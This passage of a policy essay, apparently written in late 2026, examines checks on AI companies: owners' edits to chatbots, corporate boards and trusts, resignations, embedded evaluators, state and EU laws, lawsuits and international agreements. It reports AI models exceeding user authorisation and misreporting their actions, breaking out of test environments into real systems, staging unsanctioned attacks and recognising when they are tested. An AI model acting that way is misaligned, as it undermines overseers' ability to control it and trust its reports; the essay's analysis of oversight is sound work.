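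The clearest case of a direct order concerned a single answer. A user asked Grok that July to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the answer was misinformation. Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day the answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects, according to *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a New York Times investigation from September 2025. The newspaper also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk had much less control over Grok's general outlook than over a particular answer, which he could change overnight.

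None of these studies asked whether models favour succession or a handover, which would be the most relevant test of the views in dispute.

### When belief and profit conflict

Incentives explain most of this conduct as well as any ideology does. Investors want light regulation, owners want products that agree with them, and founders want to beat Google. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in late 2024 and finds similar visions of the future, presented with the same rhetorical moves. Both essays, for example, present advanced AI as historically inevitable while denying that the writer is a prophet. The paper concludes that this vision comes at least partly from the companies' position and not only from their leaders' personalities. But two essays are a small sample, and the paper doesn't compare them with essays by optimists who don't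 run a company.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military under a contract worth up to $200 million, but wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might sabotage. Amodei refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon carried out its threat.

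The contract was worth little to a company whose annual revenue was then running at about $14 billion. The designation was a far greater threat because military contractors might also have to drop Claude, and Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

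Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the company, which recruits people who worry about AI, would have lost some of them by giving in. But Amodei knew the threatened penalty before he refused and could not have known how the public would react. OpenAI, under much the same pressure, signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said its contract ruled out the same uses, partly by relying on existing law, so the two companies' principles may be more alike than their decisions were. Still, if incentives alone explained the decisions, the companies should have made more similar ones.

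In other cases, by contrast, companies gave up earlier commitments. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Demis Hassabis, one of those founders, co-signed the announcement, citing global competition. In the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. One of its founders said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals carried on.

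Companies may keep a principle that costs them money but abandon it if keeping it would make them fall behind in the race. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that had failed its alignment tests fits this pattern if the company expected to release another soon, as it did. A handful of cases can't establish the pattern, but it is consistent with the experiment in which falling behind led people to make unsafe choices.

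The principles in these cases all required restraint. There is no comparable record of an AI company giving up profit to speed up AI's takeover from humanity. Such a case would be hard to find because faster development is usually profitable, so an accelerationist or successionist can follow the doctrine and make money at the same time.

### Compared with the eugenicists and Song Jian

Private fortunes also funded the American eugenicists at first, but they shaped legislation more directly, because Virginia and then other states drew on Laughlin's model law. Sterilisation continued for decades after their funding ended. The investors around Trump have so far obtained mostly orders and proposals, which the next president could withdraw. A federal statute that overrode state laws would be much harder to undo, and it would also prevent opponents of the AI companies who lose at the federal level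 from turning to state legislatures.

Song Jian influenced policy without needing wealth or votes because a few leaders were receptive and his critics could not rerun his forecast. Sacks and his colleagues had similar access to an already sympathetic leader, but Democratic legislators, groups like EPIC and a well-funded Anthropic could all contradict them in public.

Neither Song nor the eugenicists had anything like model training. They had to persuade officials before their ideas affected anyone, whereas Musk changed what Grok told its users from one day to the next. Users can respond by switching to another chatbot, but only if they notice the change.

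## Checks inside AI companies: boards, owners and staff

A chatbot's users have no say in what its maker builds next. Inside the company, directors, owners and staff might be able to stop a project. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to reinstate him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to quit.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

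OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a commercial subsidiary, and investors could not remove the directors. On November 17 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest backer (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The board took Altman back, and the directors most worried about safety lost their seats.

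Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". He compares them with the independent directors whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Those directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. The next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent selling rights, the outcome they had tried to prevent.

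Fried is right that the firing backfired, but Altman would also still be in charge if the board had done nothing. The directors had explained very little, so employees had almost no evidence against Altman. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, more than two years too late to win over the staff.

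In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the corporation's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions. The Foundation must concentrate on safety and security, and its safety committee can veto decisions on those matters, including a model's release.

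Fried doubts that this will restrain the company much. He says Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it, so the overseers would mostly be vetoing their own decisions. He also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if the structure makes its shares hard to sell.

### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic's founders designed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before they needed it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect and remove some of its directors and eventually a majority. The company's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the technology becomes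 more powerful, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized that clause. Fried thinks the clause makes the trust workable, because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them won't go too far. Both could be right, since trustees who never go further than investors will accept probably won't stop a profitable model.

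*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the company's board as of October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders had elected one director, and the trust had the right to elect four. But one of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. For at least five months, then, the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to elect. Each side had three directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

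The November listing kept the trust's four board seats and gave the founders new power over the election of the other three directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to decide those elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

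| Body | Whom it can remove | Who can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | The chief executive | Nobody formally; in practice, the staff |
| OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Every company director | Nobody inside the company; attorneys general can enforce the conditions |
| Anthropic's trust | Four of seven directors | Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders; since then, founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing |
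| Anthropic's founders, since November 2026 | Three of seven directors | Nobody, until fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |

The reading in the table comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he is right, the listing weakened Fried's argument, because outside investors can't reach a simple majority of the general vote without the founders. That would leave the trustees safer from being overruled by outside investors, but the people best placed to overrule them include the executives they are supposed to watch.

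The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it. They could also replace directors with others who could overrule the executives, which might take weeks. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The four serving in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In June, Fried said that nothing had yet tested the trust.

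### OpenAI shelves a model

Safety rules can stop a release faster than a board can. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One test measured whether the model kept to what users had authorised, and the other whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

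The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He rejects the idea that it was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI had also recently paused development of some models over similar concerns.

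Still, this was a fairly easy test of self-restraint. OpenAI had plenty to sell, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It kept the base model for later versions and released a successor in November. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so cancelling the model also made commercial sense. The test would be harder for a company that had fallen behind its competitors and had a model that customers loved and only the safety team feared.

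A rule that compares each model with the last one can also let the danger grow. Suppose two models each overstep their authority in 1 per cent of tasks, but users give the newer one ten times as many tasks. The newer model passes the comparison but causes ten times as many incidents. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was not especially safe either. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

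A rule about releases also doesn't cover what happens before release. That summer, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring worked. It could do this without losing customers. On the larger question of slowing down, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic commits in its share filing to do little on its own beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and treats the rest as a matter for the whole industry.

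### Resignations and warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. By then his post had more than 115 million recorded views.

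Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had said much the same before Coxon. He may have been more persuasive because colleagues confirmed what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates such candour, at least from senior staff.

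Such openness is fairly new. In an interview that Herbst quotes, Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, recalled that when he joined, nobody at any level could discuss human extinction publicly. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Anthropic acknowledged that it too had put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. In a statement reproduced in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, it said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

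Researchers who are allowed to criticise their company aren't necessarily allowed to publish their evidence. A researcher can say that executives are privately afraid without breaking any confidence that a court would protect, but may breach a contract by publishing test results for an unreleased model. Most American whistleblower laws may not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what alarms these researchers is legal.

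### Whether worried staff should leave

Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Scott Alexander argued against a general exodus in his essay "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He would prefer every government to agree on a pause. Failing that, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead, so that they can agree on a pause among themselves and use their lead to make AI safe. He thinks this fallback gets worse if their worried staff resign, because less careful people will be building the most advanced models.

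In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts Alexander's point that a global pause will probably not happen and that people must prepare for that. But he thinks a realistic number of resignations could help whether or not a pause happens, because they raise the alarm and may slow the race.

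Whether mass resignations would help depends heavily on how likely humanity is to survive without a global pause, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a pause, and humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving with one and a 60 per cent chance without. If a wave of resignations made a pause one percentage point more likely, the resignations would be worthwhile unless they cut the chance of surviving without a pause by more than about 0.4 points. For someone who thinks survival without a pause is 90 per cent likely, the break-even figure is only 0.06 points. People who expect alignment to go fairly well therefore have much more reason to stay.

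In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the fallback itself. He says it amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of some American technologists, in which the good side must get dangerous AI first. He judges it by a standard from Alexander's own older essays, that people should prefer methods that would still be good if everyone used them. Every company can consider itself the careful one, and OpenAI's founders said something very similar about Google. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander acknowledged some risk that the careful companies would fail to pause when the time came.

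Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a company that stops its own capabilities research, moves those researchers to alignment and products, and resumes if no rival follows. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its careful staff. However, it would have to decide when its rivals had failed to follow, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

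Much of this disagreement comes from treating different jobs alike. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its ability, so his departure took nothing from Anthropic's safety research. Alexander's worry applies better to a safety researcher like Hubinger. The effect of leaving also depends on where people go next. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and built its strongest competitor, whereas Coxon left the industry.

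The earlier dissenters did best when outsiders could act on what they knew. Palchinsky had no allies whom Stalin needed to fear, whereas Gofman and Tamplin could argue from published exposure limits, which other scientists could check. Coxon has a far larger audience than they had, but he has mostly offered testimony about what people believe, which a regulator can't test.

### Reforms and the power of investors

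The easiest improvement would be for a company to let any employee show safety results to a named outside body, even when the results concern legal conduct, and to promise in the employment contract that the employee would not lose equity for doing so. Safety committees would be more independent if most of their members had no seat on the company's board. Their rules should cover a model's use inside the company as well as its release. Trusts like Anthropic's should publish exactly who can abolish them and on what terms. In October, loops was still asking Anthropic to release its trust agreement.

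The main objection to relying on charters is that investors will prevail whatever a charter's terms. Anthropic's charter largely meets this objection. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They and other suppliers still have influence through their contracts. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, falls due in the year after September 2026. The listing raised enough to pay that, but the company's commitments total roughly $900 billion. If trustees replaced the board to stop training, the new directors would face the same bills with less revenue to pay them.

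In 2023 OpenAI's investors had no vote on the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, but employees with shares to sell did much to force his return, which investors wanted. A charter is therefore stronger when someone who owns no shares must consent to changes, as OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires. This protection depends on how the attorneys general respond if Altman asks them to loosen the agreement.

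## Checks from outside: experts, regulators, courts and voters

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to a signed agreement. Most other outsiders who examine an AI developer's work do so at its invitation, which it can withdraw.

### Independent experts

In 1953 students with Geiger counters could detect fallout without asking the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. Britain's AI Security Institute has the longest record among government testers. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 but had mostly shared the results with officials and the companies. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power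 to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute lost access for 17 days.

Outside testers can miss a lot even with full access to a finished model. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company before its release, the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The problem arose too early in development for any test of the final version to catch it.

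Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies, and in September Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". The terms that followed in November were narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four outside groups in the programme can read the company's internal messages. A second group, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

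OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI may also remove confidential material from Apollo's final report, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo did secure the right to describe publicly what it could not examine, which is valuable because it can show regulators where to look next. In 1956, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission refused to let Michigan's governor see its safety panel's report.

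Audits are also spreading because AI companies have agreed to them. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

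An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Good evidence of this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were spot-checked. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could use the same method for AI, but only a handful of groups are competent to do the audits, so it would have few auditors to assign.

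Mowshowitz reports that Apollo has also made a simpler request, for companies to tell the government how much of their research AI has taken over. Apollo is concerned about handoff, which Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines as a situation in which "humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems". This need not be deliberate. In written comments on his Senate testimony, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic released that figure voluntarily. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on such releases, which are patchy, and that the first transparency laws don't focus on the automation of AI research.

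A single percentage could mislead, though, because AI might do 90 per cent of the work while people still made every important choice, or 30 per cent while nobody reviewed the important choices. The reports would be more useful if they also listed which decisions still need a person's approval, such as starting a large training run or changing the monitoring.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argues more broadly that testing is not enough and that countries must also harden their defences, according to Stan's *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (2026). He is right that an evaluator in San Francisco can't protect a hospital from a model built elsewhere. Evaluators also can't certify that a model is safe. The AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend,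 in a letter to the prime minister quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). A good evaluator can still show that a company's claim is false, which is roughly what Gofman and Tamplin did for the AEC's exposure limit.

### Regulators separate from promoters

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Fifty years later, governments' AI laws are uneven in how they separate those two roles.

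| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Yes |

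California sends incident reports to its emergency services office and leaves enforcement to its attorney general, neither of which has the job of promoting AI. The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when nobody has broken a law. Most whistleblower statutes lack this protection, but California's law extends it only to those employees. The fines are very small. At the rate Anthropic was earning in February 2026, a $1 million fine was less than forty minutes' revenue, while the maximum European fine would have been about $420 million.

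The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. But its AI Office belongs to the department that also promotes AI in Europe, the arrangement Congress abandoned. The Commission has shown some sympathy for the industry's complaints. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months.

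A bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 came closer still to recreating the AEC. It would bar companies from releasing advanced AI unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. That department inherited the AEC's weapons and research work after the split, and it now has a programme to speed up science with AI. It does have the computers and security clearances, which is presumably why the senators chose it. A separate AI regulator would also face the shortage of qualified people that worried congressional staff in the 1950s.

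Besides the FRONTIER Act, members of Congress have seen a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating and that Politico published in October. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

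The rule about imminent risk matters more than the dispute over state laws. The AEC's experts found that they had too little information to call the reactor near Detroit safe, not that it would melt. Under the standard in Anthropic's draft, a government with the same finding about a model would lose in court. The obvious alternative is to make the developer prove that the model is safe, but this would amount to a ban if the AI Security Institute is right that nobody knows how to prove it.

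Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors cover every copy of the model running inside the company. A regulator could require developers to defend a list of such claims before release. The list would omit dangers nobody had thought of, but it would have revealed that information was missing at Detroit.

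Some critics of regulation think large companies will use it to get rid of small ones. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) argues that the biggest developers have positioned themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. The fear is reasonable when six companies sign an accord at the White House. It applies much less to California, where the main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

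### Courts and consumer law

In Calvert Cliffs, judges forced the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh environmental harm because Congress had already required it to. No comparable statute specifies what AI developers must examine before they train a model, so officials who want to sue them have to use older laws.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued it in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry.

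These suits can do good because they let a jury hear about injuries people have already suffered, but they are poorly suited to a disaster that hasn't happened. A private plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury. An attorney general has more freedom but must still show a deceptive statement or an unfair practice that state law covers.

The threat of damages also weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion a year. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion a year, or zero if the disaster would kill the plaintiffs and close the courts. The company therefore has far too little reason to spend money on prevention.

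In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. A company would then pay something for its near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But a jury would have to estimate how likely the enormous harm had been, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a hundred. Compulsory insurance would leave the estimate to insurers, who have money at stake. In the 1950s, insurers judged the risk of nuclear power and refused to cover a reactor for more than $60 million, and Congress responded by covering much of the rest.

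The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act before anyone proves an injury. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC's power over deceptive practices could make companies' voluntary promises somewhat enforceable. For example, a company that advertised an independent audit it hadn't had would risk FTC action. Companies may respond to that risk by promising less.

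The FTC is also not very independent. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency has since proposed a policy that would override parts of state AI laws. A federal court in California found that another part of his administration had punished Anthropic for its speech. Nothing suggests that the FTC's inquiry has such a motive, but an agency that can demand any company's safety records could do so as punishment, and courts would have to distinguish those demands from legitimate ones.

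### Voters, churches and campaigners

British ministers gave up sterilisation because they feared voters, and Indian voters ended a campaign of forced sterilisation by removing the government. AI became an issue in the American midterms of 2026, but mostly over data centres, which voters can see and whose effect they notice on their electricity bills. It is harder for them to know when a company is gradually letting AI direct its research, because they can't see it happening, and no contested race was decided by whether that should be allowed.

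Opposition to data centres could slow AI whatever the opponents' motives, because training needs enormous amounts of power. In 1974, Colorado's voters gave themselves a veto over nuclear explosions in the state, and voters elsewhere could do something similar for very large computing sites. But the explosions were meant to free gas under Colorado, so they had to take place there. A developer refused permission in one state can train the same model in another state or abroad, and the model will still affect the people who voted against the site.

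Campaigners are trying to direct this discontent at AI itself. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), Maréchal complains that political and media elites have avoided confronting the beliefs of AI's leaders, which leads policy staff to assume that the beliefs can't matter much. She wrote this in September, and by late November the heads of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Anthropic were publicly arguing about human control, so part of her complaint is out of date. Her terms "cult" and "technofascism" may also discourage the staff she wants to persuade, because the terms cover people who disagree about nearly everything, including whether to build superintelligence.

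Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he told AI scientists in October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His position rules out the fifth of Alexander's handovers and is hard to reconcile with the others.

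Pius XI's condemnation of eugenics had more effect in Britain than in the United States, mainly because British Catholics had allies in the Labour Party. Leo's influence will probably also depend on allies. Trade unions that fear for their members' jobs are likely partners, whether or not they share his theology. He seems aware of the problem, because he also said that many of the ethical principles are already known but the institutions to apply them are missing. His position on personhood has a weakness. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, a rule that denied them any standing might protect humans but seriously wrong those systems.

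### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants an international AI agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes. Britain will pursue the agreement in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

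So far these aims are not binding. The G20 works by consensus and can't enforce what it agrees. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. That order seems wrong for at least one part of the plan. Britain could give its own institute a legal right to examine models sold in Britain without waiting for other countries, and the 17-day interruption to the institute's testing may be a reason to do so.

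The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests suggests what a stronger agreement could cover. Its parties banned the explosions they could detect from a distance. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the treaty, and underground testing continued for decades. Governments can find large AI data centres by their size and power use, and can count advanced chips as they leave the few factories that make them. They can't see from outside whether a company has found a better training method or let AI run its research. A treaty limited to large training runs would be easier to verify, but it would miss much of what worries Burnham, whose main concern is AI that improves itself.

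More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). We can't tell from the letter how many of their colleagues declined to sign, but it is still the best evidence that the wish to be stopped by someone else extends beyond the few insiders Teslo met in San Francisco.

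### Costs, China and rule by experts

Restraint can do harm. As Andreessen says, needlessly delaying a model that finds medicines would lead to deaths. But most of the measures above delay very little. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and evaluators working inside the company don't keep a drug from anyone. Licences and bans can, so they need stronger evidence. Nuclear regulation was most expensive when it changed the rules for half-built reactors, which is an argument for setting rules early.

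Rivalry with China is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a short check. Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rivals by six months, and a regulator holds each new model for 14 days. With three major models a year, the holds would shorten the lead by six weeks a year, so it would last more than four years even if the rivals never slowed down. The lead could shrink faster if AI were doing most of the research, because each delay would also postpone the next improvement. A lead is also worth less if rivals can steal the technology. EconoTimes cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers, and better security would protect a lead without slowing anyone. Fear of losing a race can also lead to bad decisions, as it did when the US Atomic Energy Commission hurried its reactors to beat the Soviet Union.

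The third objection is that this history also counts against the people who cite it, because safety regulators would be experts with power over a technology that hardly anyone else understands. Josiah Wedgwood's warning about "the growing authority of specialists" would apply to them as well as it did to doctors in 1912. They could also end up like China's birth-planning commission, which kept defending a policy on which its own budget and staff depended. A new AI regulator would probably recruit from the AI safety community, and a substantial minority of that community favours a handover, if Teslo's estimate is anywhere near right. Officials who favoured a handover could block other people's AI for years and then approve the one they trusted to rule.

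Abolishing outside experts would leave the companies' own experts to decide alone. It would be better to separate questions of fact from questions of what people should accept. In 1972 a scientific committee estimated how many cancer deaths the Atomic Energy Commission's radiation exposure limit would allow, but whether that number was tolerable was not a scientific question. In the 1930s Laurence Brock's committee unanimously recommended sterilisation, but the recommendation was not adopted because the decision belonged to a minister who had to face voters.

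An AI regulator could follow the same pattern. Its staff would publish what a model can do and how sure they are, and elected officials would decide how much risk to accept. The regulator could stop a project but not order one, and its powers would expire unless the legislature renewed them. Any handover would be outside its authority. Even so, whoever writes the summary for a busy minister has a good deal of influence over the decision, as Song Jian did. Letting rival experts see the same data would counter that influence.

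### If AI advances faster than legislatures act

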